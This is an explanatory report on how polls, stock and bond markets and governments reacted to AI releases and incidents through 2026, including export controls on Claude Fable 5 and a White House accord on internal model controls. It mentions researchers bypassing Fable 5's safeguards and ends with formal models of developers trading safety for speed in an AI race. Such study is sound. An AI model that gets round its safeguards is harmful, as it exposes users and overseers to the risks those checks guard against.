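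The clearest change in opinion is partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious. Both parties lived through the same incidents, but President Trump called the warnings about AI a hoax, and many Republicans may have taken their view from him. The liberals' shift may also have begun well before July.

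Polls on the fear of extinction from AI differ mostly because they ask different questions, so comparing figures from different polls can show almost any trend. In early June, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, according to Jain. In September, 73% of Americans told Quinnipiac they were at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In October, 33% saw a high risk, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

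Such alarming news may have changed opinion so little because it confirmed what people already feared. By March, half the country thought AI was moving faster than expected and 80% were concerned about it. Alternatively, broad questions about harm and benefit may be too general to show the effect of a particular event. People gave more decided answers to questions about policy. Quinnipiac found that 47% wanted companies to slow down and another 30% wanted them to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found very little support for ending AI development completely. But there are no earlier results to compare these with, so they can't show how much opinion changed over the summer.

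All these polls took place before METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November and before the Riemann proof. The most direct test of whether those events surprised the public would be to repeat Quinnipiac's question about the pace of AI and compare the answers with March's 51%.

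## How stock markets reprice after AI announcements

A share price reflects investors' forecast of a company's future profits, which they revise throughout the trading day. Prices just before and just after an announcement are therefore a better record of surprise than most polls. But shares move for many reasons at once, so economists use a method called the event study to estimate how much of a move is due to one event.

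### Expected and abnormal returns

An event study compares a share's actual return (the percentage change in its price) with the return it would probably have had without the event. The usual version works out the second from what the whole market did that day:

expected return = α + β × market return

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Here β is the share's sensitivity to the market. A share with a β of 2 typically rises 2% when the market rises 1%. α is the share's average daily drift, which is usually close to zero. Researchers estimate both from earlier prices. *The Price of Permission* (2026), an event study of shares that became eligible for certain stock indexes, uses prices from 250 to 30 trading days before the event. The 30-day gap keeps leaks and rumours out of the estimate. Adding up the abnormal returns over several days gives the cumulative abnormal return, which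 includes reactions that start early or take time.

Nvidia's shares fell about 17% on 27 January 2025, and the company lost $589 billion in value, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Financial Express' *$500 bn wiped out* (2026) still listed that as the record in late October 2026. If Nvidia's β was 2, its α was zero and the market fell 1.5% that day, its expected return was −3% and its abnormal return was −14%, or about $485 billion of the loss. A β of 1.5 or 2.5 would change the abnormal return by less than one percentage point.

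A bigger problem is that Nvidia was part of the market it was being compared with. If the S&P 500 companies were worth about $50 trillion together, Nvidia's loss alone lowered the index by 1.2 percentage points, and the others fell by only about 0.3% on average. Measured against those other companies, Nvidia's abnormal return was about −16%. Investors also sold some of the others because of DeepSeek, so nearly all of Nvidia's 17% fall was probably a reaction to that news.

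### Overlapping news

The method fails when two pieces of news arrive together. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November 2026, the same day the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq fell 5.5%. The Straits Times' *Nasdaq posts biggest daily drop in 19 months* (2026) attributes the falls to fear that Democrats, who had just won control of Congress, would regulate AI and slow the building of data centres. IBTimes UK's *Nvidia Stock Tumbles Alongside Qualcomm, Pushing Nasdaq to Its Worst Session* (2026) adds rising interest rates, the industry's debts and a weak forecast from the chipmaker Qualcomm. Even the election is a doubtful explanation, since the S&P 500 had its biggest gain in three months the day after the vote. Nobody could separate the effect of METR's assessment, if it had any, from the effects of the other news.

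Nvidia fell a little over 9% that day and lost almost $450 billion. With a β of 2, its expected return was −8.7%, so its abnormal return was close to zero. The dollar loss was three-quarters as large as the one in January 2025, but it reflected almost no news specific to Nvidia.

The market's reaction to the Riemann proof is just as hard to study. Levent Alpöge announced the proof on 20 November, when Nvidia closed 14% lower amid a reported inquiry into its accounts. Nvidia fell 23% that week (Phillips, 2026, *Nvidia Stock Just Lost $900 Billion in Its Worst Week Since 2008*). Anthropic had been a public company for one day. Its shares had briefly risen from their offer price of $83 to $115, but by 24 November they were below the offer price (The Korea Times, 2026, *Nvidia, Anthropic and other AI stocks get back to tumbling*). That drop is weak evidence of how investors judged the proof,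 because they were selling AI shares of every kind, mainly out of worry that AI might not earn enough to justify what companies were spending on it.

The largest move of the autumn came from a change of management. Nvidia's shares rose 31.5% on 23 November, when Jensen Huang returned as chief executive after resigning over a personal scandal. Khaleej Times' *Nasdaq, S&P 500 fall as Nvidia-driven AI rally unwinds* (2026) values the gain at nearly $1 trillion. The shares had fallen far less when he resigned on 12 November. The Free Press Journal's *Jensen Huang Slips To 13th Position On Forbes Rich List* (2026) reports that they fell as much as 14% during the day but closed only 4.3% lower. They had also fallen earlier that week, when the scandal broke, but the fall and the rise still differ in size. Moves like these make a single company's share price a noisy measure of anything about AI.

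### Which reactions lasted

If a stock price falls after an AI announcement and then recovers although investors have learned nothing new, they probably overreacted. A lasting change probably means they learned something from the announcement.

| Event | First reaction | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard makes an error in its first advertisement, February 2023 | Alphabet falls about 8%, or roughly $100 billion | Back at its earlier price by May |
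| Chegg admits that ChatGPT is hurting sales, May 2023 | Chegg falls almost 50% | Down more than 80% further by the end of 2024 |
| Alarm about DeepSeek, January 2025 | Nvidia falls about 17% | Up about 9% the next day, and near its earlier price within a month |
| AI executives call for a slowdown, September 2026 | Nvidia falls 3.3% | Record high three weeks later |

Chegg sells homework help to students. When ChatGPT had been free for five months, Chegg's chief executive said the chatbot was reducing the number of new customers. This effect was easy to predict, but investors had little evidence of how many students were switching until they saw the company's sales figures. Chegg's share price fell and never recovered.

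Alphabet's fall looks like an overreaction, since one mistake about a telescope revealed little about a company with Google's record in AI research. But Microsoft had launched its new Bing the day before, which gave investors a better reason to worry about Google's search business. UCLA Anderson Review's *They're Calling It the AI Bull Market* notes that Alphabet, at first a supposed loser from generative AI, later joined the rally. The worry returned in October 2026, when Alphabet fell 12.6% in a day after reporting slower growth in search advertising than analysts had expected, partly because its AI search mode earned less from advertisements. Concern about its spending on AI also contributed to the fall. Investors in 2023 may have correctly identified the threat but expected it to show up in Alphabet's accounts more than three years too soon.

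The September fall followed a weekend in which Anthropic's Amodei and other executives called for slower AI development. The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports falls of 4% for Nvidia's rival AMD and about 5% for the memory makers Micron and Sandisk. Nvidia and the Nasdaq reached record highs on 6 October. Either investors decided the companies wouldn't slow down much, or better news outweighed the calls. The fall was also small enough to be partly chance, because Nvidia often moves 3% in a day for no obvious reason.

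Chance also limits what a recovery can prove. If a share typically moves 3% a day in either direction, it typically moves about 13% over 20 trading days (3% × √20), so chance could explain much of a recovery from a 17% fall within a month. Investors also received new information while Nvidia was recovering. In the two weeks after the DeepSeek panic, Alphabet and Amazon announced much higher capital spending for 2025, which showed that two of the largest buyers of AI chips had no plans to cut back. Alphabet's planned spending for 2026 was higher still, at $195 billion to $205 billion. The fear that cheap training would shrink the demand for chips turned out to be wrong, at least for those two years.

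### Evidence from many companies and releases

Researchers can reduce the noise by studying many companies or releases. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2023), in *Generative AI and Firm Values*, estimated how much of each American company's work generative AI could do. They followed an imaginary portfolio that bought the most exposed companies and bet against the least exposed, so that market-wide moves largely cancelled out. It gained 5% in the two weeks after ChatGPT's release. The effect was stronger for companies with more data of their own.

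ChatGPT was barely more capable than the models already available through OpenAI's programming interface, so investors who responded to its release were reacting mostly to wider access and attention. But this is one event, and exposed companies tend to be in different industries from unexposed ones, so anything else that favoured their industries in early December 2022 could have produced the same gain.

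*The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) covers 29 releases by leading developers and 36 by others. It compares the companies whose shares are most sensitive to AI with those whose shares are least sensitive. The most sensitive shares did better by 1.1 percentage points over the three days around a leading developer's release, and by 0.3 points around other developers' releases. For leading developers' releases, the advantage was only 0.7 points over the release day and the day after, so more than a third of the three-day gain came on the day before the release. Investors seem to have anticipated some releases or heard about them beforehand.

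A smaller event study, *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026), covers early 2026, when investors worried that products from Anthropic and its rivals would replace software and services. Around 24 February, trading roughly doubled both in the shares of service vendors and in a comparison group, but prices fell most sharply among the companies whose revenue AI threatened most directly. The paper presents its findings as exploratory.

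### Bond yields

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines US government bonds, whose payments don't depend on any AI company's profits. If investors think AI could change the whole economy, the price they pay for bonds due in ten or twenty years should change. A bond's yield is the annual return that its price implies. A bond that costs $67.56 and pays $100 in ten years yields 4%, and if its price rises by 1%, the yield falls to 3.9%.

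In a study of 30 AI releases by four developers, from ChatGPT to GPT-5.2, long-term bond yields fell around the release dates, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The decline began 10 to 15 trading days before the release. Sixteen of the releases were in 2025, so many of the periods overlap, and the analysis treats each day's change in yields as the sum of the effects of all nearby releases.

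To see whether chance could explain the pattern, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates. A result this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time for the 15 trading days on either side of a release, after a correction for testing many bonds, and 13% of the time for 30 days on either side. A second test, which allows for one company's release prompting another's, gave 8% and 15%. The evidence is therefore fairly good for the shorter period and weak for the longer one.

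They also divided the releases by whether the Metaculus forecast date for general AI moved earlier or later afterward. Yields fell significantly only around the 17 releases after which forecasters expected faster progress. This is consistent with investors responding to surprise, since all 30 releases were major.

The fall in yields is odd. In standard theory, people who expect to be much richer or who fear extinction have less reason to save, so yields should rise. Taken literally, the fall means that the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. Thirty such releases would take 1.5 points off forecast annual growth, which is hard to believe.

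thetwocents, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, also doubts that investors had become more pessimistic about growth. Andrews and Farboodi list several alternatives. AI may enrich wealthy people who save much of their income and buy bonds, or it may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Their data can't settle which is right.

Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields on 30-year inflation-protected bonds fell by 0.07 to 0.10 percentage points after releases of closed models and rose by 0.07 to 0.09 points after releases of open ones. Neither result is statistically firm, but if the difference is real, it is another reason not to treat all releases as the same kind of news.

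Andrews and Farboodi found no clear response in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. For Nvidia, this is only weak evidence of no effect. A share that moves about 3% a day will typically move about 23% over 60 trading days by chance alone. Averaging 30 releases still leaves about 4% of noise, which would hide an effect of one or two percent.

### How a published fact can move prices

DeepSeek published its training cost a month before Nvidia's share price fell. If share prices reflected all public information at once, the figure should have moved them in December.

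One answer is that investors knew the published training cost but hadn't decided what it meant. Suppose that Nvidia would be worth half as much if cheap training led companies to buy far fewer chips, and that in December investors gave this a 4% chance. The price would then be 2% lower than if they had ruled it out. The shares would fall another 17% if investors raised that chance to about 37%, even if the published cost stayed the same.

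In December, a reader of DeepSeek's report could not be sure that the reported training cost was true, that the model was as good as its test scores, or that cheaper training would lead companies to buy fewer chips rather than more. Engineers could judge the model and fund managers could judge the demand for chips, but hardly anyone could do both. When engineers and fund managers both trade, the price combines their judgements, so it can respond to a fact that no single reader fully understands. By late January outsiders had run R1, which eased the doubt about quality.

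This explanation fits Chegg well. Investors had doubted that students would give up a paid service for a chatbot that made mistakes, but sales data showed that they would, and the share price stayed down. The explanation fits Nvidia less well, whose share price soon recovered. Some investors probably sold in January because they expected others to sell once the story was widely reported, whatever they thought of the figure.

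Specialists who understood the cost figure had little reason to sell. Amodei thought it was roughly on trend, which implied nothing new about demand for chips. In December, a trader who foresaw the panic could have bet against Nvidia, but would have had to hold the bet for a month without knowing when, or whether, other investors would notice.

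## How governments responded to perceived leaps

Investors can act on a new belief about AI within seconds, but governments usually need a proposal, a legal power and political support. The same announcement may therefore lead to a government order within days or to nothing for years. The best-known explanation is in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) by the American political scientist John Kingdon, which draws on his interviews with people working on health and transport policy in Washington.

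Kingdon described three processes that run mostly independently. Officials come to see a condition as a problem, often after a crisis or an alarming statistic. Specialists work on solutions, which they may promote for years before anyone powerful takes an interest. Elections, the public mood and changes of personnel determine what leaders are willing to do. Sometimes an event brings the three together and opens what Kingdon called a policy window, and people who already have a solution hurry to attach it to the problem before attention moves on. On this account, an event can explain when a government acted, but what it did depends on the proposals already in circulation.

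### After ChatGPT and GPT-4

The first prominent demand for action came from outside government. On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's release, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter. Its signatories, who eventually numbered more than 30,000, asked all developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if developers refused. No leading developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. The letter was not tied to a bill, and no agency could have enforced its demands. However, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on AI law shared some of its concerns and called for an international summit.

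On 16 May a US Senate subcommittee questioned OpenAI's Sam Altman. Senator Richard Blumenthal opened the hearing with a recording of an AI clone of his voice reading a statement that ChatGPT had written. Altman proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Senators from both parties were receptive, but Congress never passed a licensing law. A year later, four senators led by Chuck Schumer published a roadmap of ideas instead of a bill.

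The European Union moved more slowly but already had a draft law. In 2021 the European Commission, its executive, had proposed an AI Act that regulated AI according to its use, with strict duties for uses such as hiring. General-purpose models have no single use, so they fitted the draft badly. France, then chairing the member states' negotiations, proposed provisions for them in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further by adding duties for the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy tried to replace these with codes of conduct that November, and negotiators reached a compromise in December.

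Under the compromise on the EU's AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must provide some documentation. A model trained with more than 10^25 calculations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer must also assess and reduce that risk. ChatGPT almost certainly made these rules stronger, but it didn't create the law or the idea of covering general-purpose models. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, 32 months after ChatGPT's launch and five days before GPT-5's.

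President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 built partly on voluntary safety commitments that his staff had negotiated with AI companies in July and September. It required developers to tell the government about models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025, the same day DeepSeek released R1. The Republican platform had promised the repeal six months earlier, so no news about AI prompted it.

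Two days after Biden signed the order, Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced it in June. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a non-binding declaration that recognised the potential for catastrophic harm. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the American and British governments declined to sign the final statement.

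The staff and institutions lasted longer than the diplomacy. Britain used the summit to launch what is now the AI Security Institute, which tested Claude Opus 4.5 before the model's release. An American counterpart continued under a new name after Biden's order was revoked. The summit also led to the international report, whose annual schedule Bengio and his co-authors later found too slow to keep up with AI.

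### After DeepSeek

Within eight days of Nvidia's fall on 27 January 2025, Taiwan, Texas and Australia had banned DeepSeek from government devices, and several South Korean ministries soon blocked it too. Officials could act this fast because they had a precedent. Congress had banned the Chinese-owned app TikTok from federal devices in December 2022 out of the same fear that the Chinese government could obtain users' data. That risk didn't depend on DeepSeek's training cost, and it had already existed in December, when DeepSeek's chatbot ran on V3. But more people were now using the chatbot, presumably including some civil servants, so it made sense to respond to its popularity even if R1 wasn't a large leap.

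DeepSeek also renewed debate about the restrictions the United States had placed on sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Critics argued that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Supporters replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on H800s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the original limits and could legally sell to China until October 2023. Amodei added that companies spend what they save through efficiency on training better models, so the number of chips would matter as much as ever. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the chip restrictions, not money.

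DeepSeek's R1 was weak evidence for either side of the debate over US chip export controls. The tighter controls were only 15 months old, and chips bought before a ban remain useful for years. Most participants in the debate had held their positions before January 2025, and the panic over R1 mainly drew more attention to them.

The next target was the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the tighter limits. It still ran finished models well, and Chinese companies ordered more H20s as demand for DeepSeek's models grew. Within days of the panic, leaders of a House committee on China urged the White House to consider restricting the chip. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia announced a charge of up to $5.5 billion. In July the administration reversed the decision during trade talks with China, after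 lobbying by Nvidia's Jensen Huang, although nothing about AI had changed enough to explain the reversal.

The controls have kept changing since. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the administration agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped. Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China. On 16 November 2026 the department issued an interim rule against Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres. The scandal that briefly cost Huang his job, which was unrelated to any model, has also helped supporters of tighter controls from both parties, who want to attach them to the annual defence bill.

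On 23 January 2025, four days before Nvidia's shares fell over DeepSeek, Trump ordered officials to produce an AI Action Plan within 180 days. The plan, published that July, was partly a response to DeepSeek. It encouraged American developers to release open models and directed officials to evaluate Chinese ones. Without DeepSeek there would still have been a plan that July, probably with less about Chinese models.

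### Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6

The American government took a more direct role after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and emphasised how dangerous it could be in the hands of hackers. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* traces the summer's restrictions to that announcement. Trump was due to sign an order on government access to new models on 21 May, but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. He reportedly changed his mind after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and other technology leaders (Mitchell 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

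He signed a weaker version on 2 June. It let developers volunteer to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework for AI Oversight and Cybersecurity* notes that officials had earlier considered 90 days, and that participation might be close to compulsory in practice. The order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

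Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used a different power, export controls, to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable 5, a safeguarded model built on the same system as the more restricted Mythos 5, on 9 June. To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut both models off for everyone. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

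Officials acted on a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the technique had exposed only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any bypass. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set out in law. Speaking to Fox Business for *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official instead blamed the company's response to problems with the release.

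Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the flaw, and the directive didn't include enough detail for outsiders to judge how serious it was. The Decoder reports that the company had worked with the government on Fable 5's security before the launch, and that officials hadn't objected to the planned release. It also points to an earlier dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over military and surveillance uses. A bypass that officials learned of after the launch explains the timing better than a sudden rise in capability, since they already knew the model was powerful.

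The controls lasted 18 days. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government. Access to Fable 5 began returning on 1 July.

On 26 June, at the US government's request rather than under an order, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose details it had shared with the authorities. Altman told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer, and TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* quotes his objection to "the government picking the customers". OpenAI later released the model to the public. The administration finished its voluntary testing framework by the start of August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White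 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Neither the government nor the companies have to release the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

### The September accord and the November alarm

On 29 September, after the Hugging Face break-in and about two weeks after AI executives called for a slowdown, Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page White House accord. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a supervisory committee of the board. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) compares the accord with the commitments Biden negotiated in 2023, and notes that the signatories thought turning the steps into law might make sense only "over time".

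On 3 December officials met the companies to set deadlines, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. Each company is to have an internal team and hire an auditor by 31 December 2026, adopt minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027, and "aim" to hold a first meeting of the board committee by the same date. The accord was therefore still active after two months, but how much the companies will do won't be clear until the deadlines pass. The accord does not let the government punish a company that does too little.

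Lawmakers reacted quickly to the Axios report of 24 November on employees' fears about unreleased models. *The flashing red lights couldn't be brighter* (Mills, 2026) reports that by the next day Senator Mark Kelly had called for safeguards and independent examiners inside the companies, and Senator Bernie Sanders for an immediate pause in advanced AI development. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that Representative Greg Casar wanted the employees to speak to the public directly. Senator Brian Schatz said putting the matter off until next year was indefensible.

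Congress is still likely to be slow to respond. Democrats won both chambers on 3 November but don't take control until January. Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Members of both parties have formed an AI safety caucus in the House. Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act, an AI safety bill, to add audits of AI systems that help build their successors, though her Republican co-author hasn't yet agreed to the changes. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, so the political support may outlast the news coverage.

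### Events or trends?

| Response | Time since the event | Earlier draft or model | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate hearing, May 2023 | 9 weeks after GPT-4 | None | No licensing law |
| Biden's executive order, October 2023 | 11 months after ChatGPT | Voluntary commitments | Revoked after 15 months |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | 11 months after ChatGPT | None | Declaration without force, lasting institute |
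| EU rules for general-purpose models, agreed December 2023 | 12 months after ChatGPT | Draft law of 2021 and amendments of 2022 | In force |
| Bans on DeepSeek, from January 2025 | Days after Nvidia's fall | TikTok bans | No prominent reversals |
| H20 restriction, April 2025 | 10 weeks after Nvidia's fall | Chip controls of 2022 and 2023 | Reversed after 3 months |
| Fable 5 directive, June 2026 | 3 days after release | Existing export powers | Lifted after 18 days |
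| White House accord, September 2026 | About 2 weeks after calls for a slowdown | Commitments of 2023 | First deadlines on 31 December 2026 |

The fastest responses all used tools that officials already had. How long a response lasted depended largely on who could undo it. A president or department can cancel its own order, and did so in three of these cases, whereas the EU would have to amend a law to undo its response. The device bans have lasted even though they are easy to undo, probably because they cost governments little and had few opponents.

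The best evidence that governments react to high-profile events is their lack of response when capability rose without one. Two large steps on the Epoch index in late 2024 prompted no prominent government response. Seventeen days after OpenAI previewed o1, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety precautions for the largest models. The veto isn't evidence that he ignored o1, because his stated reasons concerned the bill's design and he faced a legal deadline, but o1 evidently put little pressure on him to sign. A few months later, R1 prompted bans on several continents, although it set no record on the index.

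Matching government responses to events can mislead, because developers now release models so often that almost anything a government does comes soon after a release. The AI Action Plan shows that the order of events can mislead even in a quieter year.

Several important policies also began without a leap. The chip controls of October 2022 came seven weeks before ChatGPT, and officials justified them by citing the growing military value of advanced computing. In January 2023 the US standards agency NIST published a guide to managing AI risks that Congress had requested about two years earlier. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts to study frontier models, and their June 2025 report shaped SB 53, which he signed that September. The last big release before the signing was GPT-5, which had disappointed people. These cases suggest that trends influence policy too, but mostly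 through specialists and more slowly than front-page news does.

Two stories in November 2026 allow a comparison of how politicians respond to a trend and to hidden models. METR published its assessment of Anthropic on 5 November, and ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported the main finding that day. The senators Mills quotes were reacting to the employees' fears. The comparison is only partial, because Mills was writing about reactions to her own outlet's reporting, and METR published two days after an election, when few politicians were looking for a new subject. The new audits in Trahan's bill address the development METR had measured, although nobody has reported that METR's study prompted them.

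### The cost of each mistake

A government that waits for a visible leap starts late, and developers' internal models keep improving while officials work. The earlier formula for the gap just before a release also gives the gap at the time a government responds, if its response time replaces the release interval. With a release lag of three months and a doubling time of four months, internal models would be 1.8 times as capable as the model that prompted the response if the government took a week, and 13.5 times as capable if it took a year. Progress was slower than this in 2023, but the time horizon of the best public models still grew about 80-fold between ChatGPT's launch and o1's full release in December 2024, eight months before the EU's duties took effect.

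Lawmakers can allow for a trend by setting a threshold that future models will cross. Few models had exceeded the EU's threshold of 10^25 training calculations when negotiators agreed on it, and by Epoch AI's count more than 30 had done so by mid-2025. But a fixed threshold becomes less accurate as methods improve. DeepSeek V3, for example, roughly matched GPT-4o with less than a third of that much computation. The Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, but someone has to notice the model first.

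Acting on a jump that did not happen also does harm. The H20 restriction cost Nvidia billions of dollars and lasted three months, too short to slow Chinese developers much. Anthropic objected that the Fable 5 directive had withdrawn a product from hundreds of millions of people over a narrow flaw, and that the same standard would stop nearly all new releases.

Restrictions on release can also make the next leap look larger. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* cites the limits on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to argue that holding back public models, without also slowing development and internal use, leaves society less able to understand and react to the technology. At a doubling time of four months, the 18-day freeze added about 11% to the gap between internal and public models. A 30-day review of every model would add 19%, and the 90 days that officials first considered would add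 68%, unless companies ran the review alongside their own testing. The essay concedes that delay probably reduces the short-term risk of misuse once models can help people cause a catastrophe. Its conclusion is tentative and applies less to the Fable 5 directive, which also barred Anthropic's foreign employees and so may have slowed internal use.

Which mistake to risk depends on how likely the leap is to be real. If acting on a false jump costs F, failing to act on a real one costs R, and p is the probability that the jump is real, acting is the cheaper choice when

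p > F / (F + R)

If missing a real danger would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, a 10% chance of danger is enough to justify acting. A measure that is easy to reverse does less harm if the alarm proves false, so weaker evidence can justify it. A restriction with a fixed end date and published reasons would therefore be easier to defend than a permanent one, or than the Fable 5 directive, which had neither an end date nor published reasons.

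Officials can sometimes reduce uncertainty before they act. At the December meeting on the accord, officials repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography. Such a statement can prevent a hasty response to a leap that is only apparent, provided the government has experts who can judge the discovery and the public trusts their conclusions.

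## Belief in a rival's lead: the Soviet bomb, Sputnik and the missile gap

The United States built the atomic bomb partly because scientists and officials feared that Nazi Germany, which never came close, would build one first. Albert Einstein, whose 1939 letter had alerted President Roosevelt to the danger, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known Germany would fail. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) uses the project to show how fear of a rival can outweigh caution. The physicist Edward Teller worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged the government to wait for more calculations. His colleagues calculated that ignition was improbable, but they remained uneasy until they had tested the bomb.

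A government acts on what it thinks its rival has, so a false belief can have the same effects as a true one. The belief can even become true if the rival sees the build-up and responds. Fear of Germany doesn't explain everything the Manhattan Project did, though. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner, who argued that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose.

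### Speed against safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c, set at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

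A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. But its AI is now more likely to cause a disaster if it does win, which costs it ε/n. The gain equals the cost when

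s = µ / (e × n)

or at complete safety, if the formula gives more than 1. Two bitter enemies with µ = 1 choose a safety level of one half, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With four such teams it is 75%. A larger µ makes the race safer, because teams then differ more in ability and have less to gain by cutting corners.

Knowledge changes these choices. If each team knows only its own capability, weak teams cut corners and strong ones are more careful. If every team knows every capability, the leader looks at the gap Δ between itself and the next team, and chooses a safety level of Δ/e (or 1 if that is smaller). At that level the second team would gain nothing by cutting its own safety to catch up. The formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

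| µ | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

In every row, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. Whether it is more dangerous for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on µ and e. When each team knows only its own capability, a disaster is likely only if the winner is weak, which means that all the teams are weak. When every team knows all the capabilities, the race is dangerous whenever the top two teams are close, however strong they are. As µ grows, close races become rare more slowly than races in which every team is weak, so knowing rivals' capabilities eventually becomes more dangerous than knowing only one's own.

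### When openness makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues assume that the team with the highest score always wins. Real research involves luck, so Emery-Xu and colleagues give the lower-scoring side a chance. In their model two states compete, and the probability that state 1 wins is

P = e^(m × k₁) / (e^(m × k₁) + e^(m × k₂))

Here k₁ and k₂ are the states' scores, e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity, and m is decisiveness, or how much a small lead matters. A state that leads by 0.2 wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 73% if m is 5 and 98% if m is 20.

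When decisiveness (m) is low, a slightly higher score adds little to the chance of winning, so states have much less reason to cut corners. Low decisiveness also changes the effect of openness. States compete less when they learn they are far apart and harder when they learn they are close. In the main worked example (µ = 1.44, enmity 0.9), openness is riskier than partial secrecy only when m is above about 6. The 2013 model couldn't show this because its m is in effect infinite. Even in that model the extra danger from openness may be small, since at the same settings its formulas give a danger of about 49% with either openness or partial secrecy.

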